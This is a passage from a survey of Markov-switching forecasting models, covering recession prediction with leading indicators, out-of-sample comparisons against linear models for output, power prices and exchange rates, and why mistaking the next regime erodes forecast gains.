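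Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the chance of leaving high growth is 5%. A switch then requires the hidden variable to fall in the lowest 5% of its distribution, where its average is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. The average shock to production in the month of the switch is therefore half of that, −1.03 standard deviations, or about −0.7 percentage points with Filardo's variance. An analyst who assumes independence will attribute part of that drop to the low regime's mean and so forecast too steep a decline for later months.

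In a version by Chang, Choi and Park (2017), this month's shock is correlated with next month's movement in the hidden variable, so a bad month can raise the probability of a recession the next month.

### From dating recessions to predicting them

Filardo found that the regimes inferred from industrial production closely matched the official recessions and that many of the indicators helped to predict turning points. *A further test of the influence of leading indicators* (1998) says the indicators substantially improve the dating of business cycles, but objects that industrial production is a very narrow proxy for the whole economy. Dating is also easier than forecasting because it can use production figures from the recession itself. A forecaster has to rely on the relationship between the indicator and the next regime, and that relationship can break down.

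Psaradakis and Sola (2017), in *Markov-Switching Models with State-Dependent Time-Varying Transition Probabilities*, describe a case from earlier work by Morten Ravn and Sola. Growth in M2, a broad measure of the US money supply, significantly affected the transition probabilities in a sample that ended before the definition of M2 changed, and the regimes matched the official recessions. When the sample extended past the change, the effect was no longer significant and the regimes no longer resembled recessions and booms.

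To see how much such breaks matter, Psaradakis and Sola simulated series in which the transition coefficients switched, then fitted a model with fixed coefficients. The estimates were badly biased, even with 6,400 observations. In a typical simulated series, the fixed-coefficient model identified past regimes as well as the correct model did, but its transition probabilities were far from the true ones. A model that dates past regimes well may therefore still give poor warnings of the next turn.

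*Reconnecting the Markov switching model with economic fundamentals* (Erlandsson, 2003) points out that maximum likelihood estimation creates another problem for anyone who wants an early warning, because it can favor an indicator that signals a recession only at the last moment. Suppose one indicator gives a 10% chance of a switch in each of the last ten months before a recession, and another gives no chance until the final month and then 90%. The probability of a switch at exactly the right date is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 4%, with the first indicator and 90% with the second. The likelihood is therefore higher with the second, even if the first describes how recessions really come about. When a model includes both, the first appears insignificant.

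The second indicator gives only one month's notice, whereas Erlandsson says an interest-rate change takes 12 to 24 months to affect the economy. He also found that likelihood-ratio tests give significant results for indicators too often in samples of limited size, which weakens the one-in-2,000 result for industrial production.

His remedy is to subtract a penalty from the likelihood whenever the transition probabilities fluctuate sharply. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, which the data do not determine. On US output, the penalised model selected a different and much smaller set of indicators. It predicted official recessions better than the unpenalised switching models at horizons beyond four quarters, both in and out of sample, though the gain depends on the chosen weight.

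The indicators also have limits, whatever model uses them. *How Reliable Are Recession Prediction Models?* (Filardo, 1999) applied simple rules to the composite index of leading indicators, which combines ten series. A rule that signalled recession after two monthly falls in a row gave an average of ten months' warning of the six recessions from 1960 to 1990, with nine false alarms. Requiring three falls of a minimum size reduced the false alarms to two, but the average warning fell to four months and the signal for the 1990 recession came two months late. These results use revised data, which forecasters did not have at the time.

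Even the two-month rule's lead times ranged from 7 to 14 months. Filardo's switching model uses a single lag, so a fall in the indicator changes the odds of a turn for the next month only. The model can give a longer warning only if the indicator keeps falling or the forecaster can predict its path.

Evidence from the 2001 recession is mixed. *The 2001 US recession* (2004) reports that models based on the composite index did particularly well, even with the data available at the time. *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Do During the 2001 Recession?* (Stock and Watson, 2003) found that a few indicators, including share prices and unemployment claims, predicted slower growth, but none predicted the sharp slowdown that followed. The findings are compatible because an indicator can signal a turn without showing how deep the recession will be.

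### Forecasting beyond the next month

When the transition probabilities vary with the indicator, the regime forecast for k months ahead requires the product of k different transition matrices, rather than the k-th power of a single matrix. All but the first of these matrices depend on future values of the indicator.

Putting a point forecast of the indicator into the logistic curve gives the wrong probability, because the curve is not a straight line. Suppose next month's indicator is equally likely to be one point above its mean or one point below. The chance of leaving high growth in the month after is the average of 0.2% and 7.0%, or 3.6%. The chance at the indicator's mean is 1.3%, so a forecaster who used the mean would understate the risk by almost two-thirds.

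The forecaster therefore needs a full distribution for the indicator's future path. One way is to add an equation for the indicator (Psaradakis and Sola use an autoregression), simulate many paths and average the results. Errors in that equation affect the regime forecast.

### The same information in a linear model

A leading indicator can also go straight into a linear forecast. Buss (2010), in *Forecasts with single-equation Markov-switching model*, compared switching models of Latvia's quarterly output from 1995 to 2009 with linear vector autoregressions, in which each series depends on past values of all the series. The comparison shows how much regimes add once a forecaster has good leading information. It doesn't test Filardo's model, because the switching models that used indicators put them in the output equation and not in the transition probabilities.

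The table gives the lowest one-quarter-ahead RMSE for each type of model, in percentage points. Buss removed seasonal patterns and used either the change in output or the change in that change.

| Data | Leading information | Linear | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | No | 2.92 | 2.83 |
| Change | Yes | 1.75 | 1.76 |
| Change in the change | No | 2.83 | 2.65 |
| Change in the change | Yes | 1.99 | 2.45 |

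In the first pair of rows, adding leading information to the linear model cut its error by 40%, while adding switching alone cut it by only 3%. Once both types of model had the information, switching no longer gave an advantage. In the last row, the linear model was clearly better.

However, Buss's leading information was unusually good, because he assumed that forecasters knew imports, net exports, the money supply and some components of output one quarter before total output. He also tried many specifications of each type, so his best results overstate how well a forecaster would have done if they had to choose one in advance.

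## Output growth and power prices: regime forecasts against linear ones

Hamilton's model identified all seven US recessions between 1952 and 1984, but Hamilton had estimated it on the same data. A stricter test is to estimate a model on the early part of a series and use it to forecast the rest, because extra parameters almost always improve the fit to the estimation sample but improve forecasts only if the pattern they capture continues.

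### US output from 1985 to 1996

In *A comparison of the forecast performance of Markov-switching and threshold autoregressive models*, Clements and Krolzig (1998) tested both kinds of regime model on postwar US output. No model consistently beat the others or a linear autoregression, and they attributed this to the instability of models with two regimes.

Krolzig ran a similar test in 2000 with Hamilton's exact specification. He estimated the model once, on data through 1984, and forecast growth one to eight quarters ahead from each successive quarter until 1996. This gave 46 forecasts at the shortest horizon and 39 at the longest. The linear autoregression was the most accurate overall, by a small margin.

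That result could mean that regimes are of little use for forecasting, or that the economy changed after 1984. To separate the two explanations, Krolzig simulated 1,000 series from Hamilton's estimated model, so the data had regimes whose properties never changed. He then fitted each type of model to the simulated data. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecast errors, in percentage points of quarterly growth.

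| Forecasting model | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's model, true parameters | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Markov-switching, estimated | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Linear autoregression | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Threshold model | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

If the economy worked exactly as Hamilton's model describes, a forecaster who knew the true parameters would beat the linear autoregression by about 5% one quarter ahead. Having to estimate the parameters cuts the advantage to 2%, and three years ahead it is gone. Regimes would therefore improve point forecasts of output only slightly, partly because forecasters often predict the next regime wrongly.

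The real data were even less favourable, and Krolzig suspects a structural break. The timing fits, because the variance of US growth fell in 1984, just as the estimation sample ended, and later expansions were slower on average. Boldin's recession-like estimates also disappeared when the sample was extended to 1986.

Slower growth in expansions can reduce a switching model's accuracy more than a linear model's. Suppose growth settles at 0.8% a quarter and the forecaster uses a switching model without autoregressive terms, keeping its old parameters. In that model, 0.8% is a slightly weak quarter in an expansion whose mean is 1.16%. The Hamilton filter gives a recession probability of about 5%, and the model forecasts 0.96%, which is too high by the same amount every quarter. A one-lag autoregression fitted to the same earlier period predicts 0.76%, because its forecasts move towards that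 period's average of 0.74%, which includes recessions. The linear forecast is better only because the old average happens to be close to the new growth rate.

### Forecasts that start in a recession

The years from 1985 to 1996 contained only one recession, and recessions are where the two kinds of forecast differ most. Krolzig rearranges his formula for a model with one lag into a linear forecast plus a correction:

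ŷₜ₊ₖ = μ̄ + φᵏ(yₜ − μ̄) + (μ₁ − μ₂)(ρᵏ − φᵏ)(Pₜ − π₁)

Here Pₜ is the filtered probability of expansion and π₁ is the long-run share of quarters spent in expansion, which is 0.72 with Hamilton's estimates. The last bracket is 0.28 if the economy is certainly in expansion and −0.72 if it is certainly in recession. With φ at zero, the correction therefore adds 0.28 points to next quarter's growth forecast in an expansion and subtracts 0.72 points in a recession. The correction is larger in a recession because recessions are rarer, so the linear forecast is already closer to the growth expected in an expansion.

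A gain of this kind can disappear in an average over all quarters. At most three of the 46 one-quarter forecasts started in the recession of 1990–91. If errors were of similar size throughout, a model that cut the squared error by 30% in those three quarters and raised it by 2% in the other 43 would leave the average roughly unchanged.

Krolzig therefore examined that recession separately, using a model whose constant and variance depended on which of three regimes the economy was in: recession, normal growth or rapid growth. He estimated it on data to the second quarter of 1990, forecast output to the end of 1996, and repeated the exercise from each of the next seven quarters. The forecasts followed actual output much more closely than those of a four-lag autoregression. A three-regime model of output and employment growth together also did consistently better than a linear model of the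 same two series, so the improvement came from the regimes and not from the employment data.

The eight output forecasts are weak evidence, however. They all end on the same date and cover the same downturn and recovery, so they amount to little more than one observation. Even if the two models were equally good, the switching model would do better in such a comparison about half the time.

Hindsight also influenced the choice of model. Krolzig added a third regime because earlier work, including Boldin's, had shown that two were not enough for data after 1984. A forecaster in the summer of 1990 would not have had those results. In the model with employment, the rapid-growth regime never occurs after 1985, so a three-regime structure may be no more stable than a two-regime one.

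### Point forecasts for other countries

*Business-Cycle Analysis with a Markov-Switching Model* (Goodwin, 1993) applied Hamilton's model to eight developed economies. The model's turning points were close to those from traditional methods, and for most countries the tests rejected the hypothesis that business cycles are symmetric. But the model's forecasts were only marginally better than those of linear autoregressions.

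The broadest comparison covers monthly industrial production in the G7 countries from 1960 to 2000. In *Forecasting Industrial Production with Linear, Nonlinear, and Structural Change Models*, Siliverstovs and van Dijk (2003) re-estimated five models every month from the end of 1975 and forecast growth over the following one to twelve months. Unlike Krolzig's fixed estimates, theirs could adjust as new data arrived.

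Two of the five models were Markov-switching. In one, the mean and the variance switched, much as in Hamilton's model. In the other, the constant, the autoregressive coefficients and the variance all switched. The other three were a linear autoregression, a threshold model, and a linear model that used only the data since the last structural break that a statistical test detected.

With seven countries and twelve horizons, there are 84 comparisons between any two models. The linear autoregression had a lower squared error than the model with a switching mean and variance in 67 of them, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For growth over one month, the switching model's mean squared error was between 0.98 and 1.00 times that of the linear model in every country. For growth over twelve months, the ratio ranged from 0.98 to 1.07, and the linear model had the lower error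 in six of the seven countries.

Letting the autoregressive coefficients switch as well made the forecasts worse. The linear model was then more accurate in 76 of the 84 comparisons, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin. Each regime needs its own coefficients, and recessions provide relatively few months of data for estimating them.

A less accurate forecast can still be useful if it contains information the better one lacks. Siliverstovs and van Dijk therefore tested whether a weighted average of two forecasts would beat one of them alone. Adding the forecast from the model with a switching mean and variance to the linear one helped significantly in only 3 of the 84 cases, while adding the linear forecast to the switching one helped in 10.

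### Interval and density forecasts

The ranking changes when the forecasts include a measure of uncertainty. A 50% interval should contain half the outcomes, and its misses should not cluster, as they do when a model ignores changes in variance. Siliverstovs and van Dijk tested both properties together for intervals of 50%, 75% and 90%.

They also tested the density forecasts. For each outcome, they computed the probability that the forecast had given to values at or below it. If the forecast distributions are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one. A standard transformation turns evenly spread values into normally distributed ones, so a normality test can detect errors in the forecast distributions.

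The table shows each model's average rank on squared error (1 is best) and how many of the 84 tests it failed. A perfect model would fail at most about four by chance.

| Model | Rank on squared error | 50% interval | 75% interval | 90% interval | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 1.90 | 39 | 28 | 10 | 26 |
| Switching mean and variance | 2.83 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 10 |
| All parameters switching | 3.81 | 22 | 13 | 3 | 18 |
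| Threshold | 3.27 | 25 | 16 | 5 | 24 |
| Structural breaks | 3.18 | 30 | 24 | 21 | 35 |

The linear autoregression gave the best point forecasts but failed about twice as many interval tests as the switching models. The model in which every parameter switches gave the worst point forecasts, but its intervals were still much better than the linear model's. But for US production, the model with a switching mean and variance failed the 50% test at ten of the twelve horizons, the same number as the linear model.

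Another density test, which directly checks whether the probabilities are evenly spread, gave a different ranking. The structural-break model failed 5 times, compared with 18 for the model with a switching mean and variance, 23 for the linear model and 30 for the model with every parameter switching. Siliverstovs and van Dijk discount this test because 65 outcomes fell completely outside the structural-break model's forecast distributions, compared with one for each switching model.

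Part of that contrast comes from how they simulated the distributions. For the structural-break and linear models, they drew future shocks from each model's own past errors, so apart from rescaling, no simulated shock could be larger than the largest past error. For the switching models, they drew shocks from normal distributions, which have no such limit.

The comparison also does not show whether regimes were necessary. The linear autoregression had a single variance for the whole sample, so any model whose variance changed over time had an advantage. A linear autoregression with GARCH errors would have been harder to beat. In the tests on stock indices and exchange rates, single-regime models with suitable shocks often forecast risk as well as switching models did.

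### German power prices

Electricity prices seem better suited to regime models than output growth. Electricity is hard to store, so when a large power station fails or the weather changes unexpectedly, the price can jump to several times its usual level and drop back within days. These spikes are far easier to see than the start of a recession. In *Can Markov-regime switching models improve power price forecasts?*, Kosater and Mosler (2005) compared four switching models with a one-lag linear autoregression, using daily prices from the Leipzig exchange between June 2000 and July 2004.

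All five models used the logarithm of the price and allowed for weekends, holidays, a trend and the seasons. Two of the switching models followed Hamilton's approach, with one mean and variance for normal days and another for spikes. The other two treated a spike as a separate random draw, while the normal price continued to return gradually to its mean. Each approach had a basic version and a modified one, in which the spike regime meant high prices on ordinary working days but low prices at weekends and around holidays.

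Starting in August 2002, Kosater and Mosler forecast prices up to 100 days ahead, then added one day to the estimation sample and repeated this, 604 times in all. The linear model and the others showed no clear difference one or two days ahead, but the switching models were clearly better between 30 and 80 days ahead.

If the gain came from recognising spikes, it should have appeared in the short-range forecasts, because knowing today's regime adds almost nothing to a forecast a month ahead. Even with a regime persistence ρ of 0.9, only 4% of the effect of today's regime on the forecast probabilities would remain after 30 days.

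Spikes were rare in these data too, according to Kosater and Mosler, who give another reason for the long-range gain. A linear model has to fit normal prices and spikes with the same parameters, so the spikes distort its estimates of the normal price level and the seasonal pattern. A switching model assigns the spikes to their own regime, which avoids most of this distortion. In the approach with separately drawn spikes, forecasts from the normal regime alone were better than the linear model's. In the basic version of that approach, they were also better than the full switching forecasts. A linear model estimated with less weight on extreme prices might therefore achieve much of the same improvement, but the study did not include one.

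The ranking of the switching models also depended on the measure of error. The modified versions had a lower RMSE than the basic ones because they were better at predicting whether a spike would be upward or downward. On mean absolute error, which doesn't square the errors, the basic versions did about as well or better, and forecasts from the normal regime alone were sometimes the most accurate.

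Squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, and absolute error is lowest when it is the median. Suppose the log price is normally 3.4 but jumps to 5.4 on one day in fifty, and no one can tell which day. The best forecast is 3.44 for squared error and 3.4 for absolute error. A model that ignores rare spikes therefore does well on absolute error but worse on RMSE.

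Kosater and Mosler also warn that the position of the spikes partly explains their result. The larger spikes came in the middle of the test period, between calm stretches. Only short-range forecasts covered prices near the beginning, and only long-range forecasts covered prices near the end, so the horizons were tested on slightly different days.

Evidence from California suggests that regime switching improves power price forecasts only when spikes are unusually common. In 2005, Adam Misiorek, Stefan Trück and Rafał Weron found that switching models forecast prices there no better than linear ones, except in some extremely spiky weeks.

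### Comparisons since 2024

Cavicchioli (2024), in *Forecasting Markov switching vector autoregressions*, agrees with older work that linear models usually give better point forecasts out of sample, and proposes a way to improve the switching forecasts. In the simplest case, a switching forecast is an average of past observations that gives more weight to those likely to come from the regime expected next. These weights are not the best ones when the regimes are uncertain. Including observations from the wrong regime adds bias, but averaging over more observations reduces random error. Cavicchioli derives the weights that minimise the expected squared error.

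Cavicchioli applied the method to the US three-month interest rate and its gap from the ten-year rate. From January 2003 to October 2023, its squared error was 16% of the standard switching forecast's, or 59% when the weights had to sum to one. She did not compare the method with a linear model, leaving that to future research.

A linear benchmark is especially important here because the standard point forecast has the same form as a linear model's. The estimated chance of staying in the calmer regime is 0.69 and that of staying in the more volatile one is 0.31, so the regime persistence ρ is zero and the forecast is a fixed weighted sum of last month's values. An improvement as large as 84% therefore suggests that the standard forecast was a weak benchmark.

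The gap between fit and forecast also appears in *Markov Switching Multiple-equation Tensor Regressions* (2024), which covers regressions with large, structured sets of predictors. The table compares the mean squared errors of its switching model and ordinary least squares.

| Application | Least squares, in sample | Switching, in sample | Least squares, five steps ahead | Switching, five steps ahead |
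|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected volatility of shares and oil | 0.305 | 0.091 | 0.367 | 0.138 |
| US share index, predicted from oil prices | 0.442 | 0.390 | 0.199 | 0.266 |

The switching model fitted the estimation data better in both applications but gave better forecasts in only one. The forecast samples seem to be tiny. In the one-step-ahead results for the share index, every model's mean squared error equals the square of its mean absolute error, as it must when there is only one forecast.

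Markov-switching variances have a stronger record. Shang and Woźniak (2026), in *Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity*, modelled ten US economic and financial series with data to September 2025. Their model keeps the coefficients constant, but the variance of each shock follows its own Markov chain, so financial shocks can become volatile while others do not. They also allow more regimes than they expect to need, and the estimation can leave some empty.

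Switching variances improved the point forecasts by about 2 to 3% and the density forecasts more clearly. The point forecasts probably improved because the model gives volatile periods less weight when it estimates the coefficients. The forecasts were at least as good as those from stochastic volatility, a standard alternative in which the variance drifts continuously, and the switching model was much faster to estimate.

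## Exchange rates and simulated data: the cost of mistaking the next regime

A recession is often half over before a forecaster recognises it. Exchange rate regimes seem to last longer. The dollar fell against the main European currencies in the late 1970s, rose for about five years from 1980, and fell again from early 1985. If such swings really last for years, recognising one should help forecast the following quarters.

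### The dollar's long swings

Engel and Hamilton (1989), in *Long Swings in the Exchange Rate*, fitted a two-regime model to the dollar prices of the German mark, the French franc and the British pound from late 1973 to early 1988. With yₜ for the quarterly change in the currency's price, in per cent, the model is

yₜ = μ(sₜ) + σ(sₜ)εₜ

Both the mean and the standard deviation switch between regimes, and the model has no autoregressive terms. The foreign currency rises on average in regime 1 and falls in regime 2.

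| | Mark | Franc | Pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change, regime 1, % a quarter | 3.99 | 3.26 | 2.63 |
| Mean change, regime 2, % a quarter | −1.18 | −2.71 | −3.75 |
| Standard deviation, regime 1 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Standard deviation, regime 2 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Probability of staying in regime 1 | 0.848 | 0.822 | 0.927 |
| Probability of staying in regime 2 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.913 |

These probabilities imply that a regime lasts between six and fourteen quarters on average.

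Exchange-rate forecasts are usually compared with a random walk, in which nothing predicts the next change except a constant average called the drift. If the drift is zero, the forecast is the current rate. Engel and Hamilton tested the switching model against a version in which each quarter's regime is independent of the last, so that changes are as unpredictable as in a random walk. One test decisively rejected that version for all three currencies. A likelihood-ratio test rejected it for the franc and the pound but not for the mark, and they called the difference between the two tests' results disconcerting.

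To test the model on new data, they estimated it on observations through 1983, before the dollar's large reversal, and forecast from 1984 to early 1988. The table shows how much lower the model's mean squared error was than that of a random walk with drift.

| Quarters ahead | Mark | Franc | Pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 11% | 17% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| 4 | −1% | 0% | 7% |

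This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test covers 17 quarters and one major turning point, and all three currencies were measured against the dollar.

A forecast of no change also beat both models by a significant margin. Engel and Hamilton argued that this result counts against the random walk. If the exchange rate had always followed a random walk with zero drift, random-walk forecasts with and without an estimated drift would have differed only by the error in estimating it, and the gap was too large for that. The drift must therefore have changed, as it does in a switching model. Their argument is sound about how exchange rates behave, but a forecaster in 1984 would still have done better by predicting no change.

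Currency traders did not seem to expect the swings to continue either. While the dollar was rising between 1980 and 1984, forward rates (prices agreed in advance for a later exchange) generally implied that it would fall. The switching model implied that the pound would lose 3.2% a quarter during that period. Engel and Hamilton concluded that markets did not know about the long swings, though they acknowledged that investors might have wanted compensation for risk. Investors also lacked the model's parameter estimates, which used data up to 1988.

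### Thirteen exchange rates, 1986 to 1991

Engel (1994), in *Can the Markov switching model forecast exchange rates?*, repeated the exercise with 18 exchange rates. The model fitted well for the 13 that did not involve close neighbours such as the United States and Canada. Engel estimated it on data up to the first quarter of 1986 and forecast the next five years. The table shows the one-quarter-ahead results for the six rates against the dollar.

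| Currency | Squared error, random walk with drift | Squared error, no change | Squared error, switching | Correct directions out of 20, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 50.1 | 50.3 | 46.6 | 12 |
| Swiss franc | 57.1 | 58.8 | 55.3 | 13 |
| French franc | 43.8 | 40.4 | 40.1 | 13 |
| Pound | 44.5 | 41.5 | 46.1 | 11 |
| Yen | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 9 |
| Lira | 46.1 | 38.1 | 50.4 | 7 |

The pound, which had shown the largest gain in the earlier test, now showed a loss. Across all 13 rates, the switching model had a lower squared error than the random walk with drift for seven rates one quarter ahead, five rates two quarters ahead and six rates a year ahead. It beat the no-change forecast for six, three and three rates at the same horizons. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

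The model did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. It got the direction right in 147 of 260 one-quarter forecasts, compared with 132 for the random walk with drift and 121 for the forward rate. If the forecasts were independent, guessing would do at least this well only 1.7% of the time. But 12 of the 13 rates involve the dollar or the yen, so they tend to move together. If the 260 forecasts contained only as much information as 130 independent ones, that figure would rise to about 7%. At two and four quarters ahead, the model was right only 52% of the time.

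Engel suggests that long swings help the model forecast direction because it is wrong only briefly around each turn and then right for the rest of the swing. He also suggests that the squared errors were disappointing because the Louvre accord of 1987, an agreement between governments to stabilise currencies, may have started a third regime with little drift and low variance. A two-regime model estimated on data up to early 1986 could not represent that regime.

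A later, more favourable study, *Markov switching and exchange rate predictability*, reports that a model with a switching drift strongly outperformed the random walk for 9 of 12 monthly exchange rates at short horizons. Monthly data alone can't explain the difference, since Engel's general conclusions about forecasting were the same for monthly and quarterly data.

### Betting on the next regime

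Dacco and Satchell (1999), in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?*, showed that a random walk can forecast better than a switching model even when the switching model is true. They analysed the same simple model and found that a small rate of mistakes about the next regime is enough to remove the advantage of knowing the correct model.

A simple version of the argument compares two forecasters. Let d be the gap between the two regime means and π the long-run share of time in one of the regimes. The first forecaster always predicts the overall mean. Besides the ordinary shock, this forecaster's expected squared error includes the variance between the regimes, which is

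d²π(1 − π)

The second forecaster bets on one regime each quarter and predicts its mean. A correct bet adds nothing to the error from the shock, while a wrong one adds d² to the expected squared error. If a share e of the bets are wrong, the average addition is d²e. The bets therefore beat the overall mean only if

e < π(1 − π)

The right-hand side peaks at 25% when the two regimes are equally common and falls to 9% when one regime holds 90% of the time.

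Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because regimes end without warning. A forecaster who always knows the current regime and predicts that it will continue is wrong whenever it switches. Switches occur in a share 2π(1 − π)(1 − ρ) of quarters, where ρ is the regime persistence. This is below π(1 − π), the equivalent figure for forecasting the overall mean, only if ρ is greater than one half. When ρ is below one half, predicting that the current regime will continue is less accurate than forecasting the overall mean, even for a forecaster who identifies the regime perfectly.

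The next table applies these formulas to the estimates for the three currencies and to Hamilton's for US output. The last column gives the rate of mistakes about the current regime at which the gain disappears, assuming mistakes are equally likely in both regimes.

| Series | Regime persistence ρ | Highest tolerable share of wrong bets | Wrong bets if the current regime is known | Tolerable mistakes about the current regime |
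|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pound | 0.84 | 25% | 8% | 20% |
| Mark | 0.78 | 22% | 10% | 15% |
| Franc | 0.73 | 22% | 12% | 14% |
| US output | 0.66 | 20% | 14% | 9% |

Mistakes at these rates are easy to make because the mark's two regime means differ by less than one standard deviation of the quarterly shock. It therefore takes several quarters of data to tell a rising mark from a falling one.

If a random walk can forecast better than the switching model even when the switching model is true, its success in forecasting exchange rates is weak evidence that they follow a random walk. Dacco and Satchell draw this conclusion and conjecture that their result extends to other switching models.

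### Weighting the regimes instead

A forecaster doesn't have to bet. The standard switching forecast averages the two means, weighted by the probabilities of the regimes, and Krolzig builds his theory on the fact that this average has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast from the same data. Write q for the correct probability of regime 1 next quarter. The regimes then add d²q(1 − q) to the expected squared error. Averaged over all quarters, this comes to

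d²[π(1 − π) − variance of q]

A variance can't be negative, so weighting by correct probabilities never does worse than the overall mean. It does better whenever the probabilities move.

Suppose the two regimes are equally common, their means differ by d, and there is a 70% chance of regime 1 next quarter. Forecasting regime 1's mean adds 0.30d² to the expected squared error, more than the 0.25d² added by forecasting the overall mean. Weighting the two regime means by their probabilities adds only 0.21d².

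The misclassification argument therefore applies to forecasters who bet on one regime, or whose probabilities are wrong. Using a wrong probability q* instead of the correct q adds d²(q* − q)² to the error of the weighted forecast, while using the long-run share π adds d²(π − q)². If the correct probability is 0.6 and the forecaster uses 0.9, the extra error is nine times that of someone who ignores the data and uses a long-run share of 0.5. Such overconfidence can easily arise when an analyst estimates the parameters from a few swings, or when the series has moved to a regime that the sample did not contain.

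Even with correct probabilities, the gain is limited. For the pound, differences between the regimes account for about 35% of the variance of quarterly changes. Knowing the current regime would remove a share ρ² of that and so cut the mean squared error by 25%. In Engel and Hamilton's estimation sample, where the regime had to be inferred, the cut was 14%.

### Is squared error the right measure?

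Dacco and Satchell also concluded from their result that mean squared error is not an appropriate way to judge nonlinear forecasts. The choice of measure can indeed reverse the ranking. Suppose the regime means are 1 and −1, the regimes are again equally common, and there is a 70% chance of regime 1, ignoring the shocks.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
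| Bet on regime 1: forecast 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Weight the regimes: forecast 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Overall mean: forecast 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bet is worst on squared error and best on absolute error, much like the power-price forecasts that ignored rare spikes.

Engel also calculated absolute errors for the exchange-rate forecasts and reached essentially the same conclusions, so the choice of error measure does not explain their poor performance. The shocks are so large relative to the gap between the regime means that squared and absolute errors favour similar forecasts.

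Engel objects to squared error because few decisions depend on it. He cites Gordon Leitch and Ernest Tanner, who found that getting the direction right predicted the trading profits from interest-rate forecasts better than squared or absolute error did. A central bank defending a fixed exchange rate may likewise care only whether its currency is about to fall. For such users, the 147 correct directions matter more than the squared errors. A company deciding how much currency to buy also needs to know the size of the move.

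### When the regime adds nothing

With autoregressive terms, forecasts benefit less from the regimes, because the linear part already carries some of the same information. In Krolzig's formula for a switching mean and one lag, the regime's contribution to the forecast for k periods ahead is

(μ₁ − μ₂)(ρᵏ − φᵏ)(Pₜ − π₁)

It is zero when ρ equals the autoregressive coefficient φ, when the two means are equal, or when the filtered probability Pₜ equals the long-run share π₁. If ρ and φ are between −1 and 1, it also approaches zero as the horizon grows.

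The table gives the factor ρᵏ − φᵏ for several cases.

| Persistence ρ | Coefficient φ | 1 period ahead | 2 periods | 4 periods | 8 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

In the last row, identifying the current regime improves the forecast even though a ρ of zero means that the current regime doesn't help predict the next one. Suppose this period's value was 2 points above average. Half of that excess should remain next period if an ordinary shock caused all of it, but none should remain if a high regime did, because next period's regime is drawn independently. The negative regime term removes the part of the linear forecast that wrongly carries the regime's effect into the next period.

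The result changes if the constant of the autoregression switches instead of the mean. Krolzig's regime term is then the gap between the constants, multiplied by Pₜ − π₁ and by

φᵏ⁻¹ρ + φᵏ⁻²ρ² + … + ρᵏ

This sum is zero when ρ is zero, but not when ρ equals φ. For example, it is 0.5 both one and two periods ahead when ρ = φ = 0.5. Whether persistent regimes can improve a point forecast therefore depends partly on a modelling choice that may look like a technical detail.

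### Simulated series with known regimes

Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, simulated series with real regimes whose properties never changed, as Krolzig did in his test of Hamilton's model. In their four types of series, either the mean or the constant switched, with or without the variance. The two means or constants were 1 and −1, and the autoregressive coefficient was 0.2. The high regime continued with probability 0.95 and the low regime with probability 0.70 or 0.85, which makes ρ 0.65 or 0.80.

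For each design they generated 2,000 samples of 200 observations. They used a switching model and a linear autoregression to forecast the last 40 observations of each sample up to eight periods ahead, re-estimating both models as each new observation arrived. The table shows the switching model's error as a fraction of the linear model's for designs in which the mean switches and the variance stays constant at the lower of the two values they tried.

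| Periods ahead | Absolute error, ρ = 0.65 | Absolute error, ρ = 0.80 | RMSE, ρ = 0.65 | RMSE, ρ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The largest gains in any design were 12% in mean absolute error and 7% in RMSE, both one period ahead with the more persistent regimes and a switching constant. This fits Krolzig's formulas, which at ρ = 0.80 and φ = 0.2 give a regime term a third larger when the constant switches than when the mean does. For forecasts more than two periods ahead, two tests of equal accuracy showed no significant difference in over 90% of samples.

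These small gains came under favourable conditions. The forecasters knew the type of model and the number of regimes, and the regimes were easy to tell apart. Where the mean switched, the regime means were at least 2.8 standard deviations of the shock apart, compared with 2.0 in Hamilton's model of output.

### Four sources of error

To find out what limited the gains, Bessec and Bouabdallah followed Krolzig and split each forecast error into four parts. Each part is the change in the forecast when the forecaster loses one piece of information.

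To illustrate the method, suppose the published estimates for the pound are the true parameters. The pound is in its rising regime, and the filter gives that regime a 90% probability. A forecaster with slightly different estimates predicts a rise of 1.90% for the next quarter, but the pound switches to the falling regime and drops 6%.

| What the forecaster knows | Forecast | Part of the error |
|---|---|---|
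| Next quarter's regime | −3.75% | Shock: −6.00 − (−3.75) = −2.25 |
| Only the current regime | 2.16% | Future regime: −3.75 − 2.16 = −5.91 |
| Only the filtered probability | 1.62% | Current regime: 2.16 − 1.62 = 0.54 |
| The filtered probability, with estimated parameters | 1.90% | Estimation: 1.62 − 1.90 = −0.28 |

The four parts add up to the total error of −6.00 − 1.90 = −7.90 points. The switch accounts for most of it. Doubt about the current regime reduces the error in this case, because it made the forecaster less confident of a rise.

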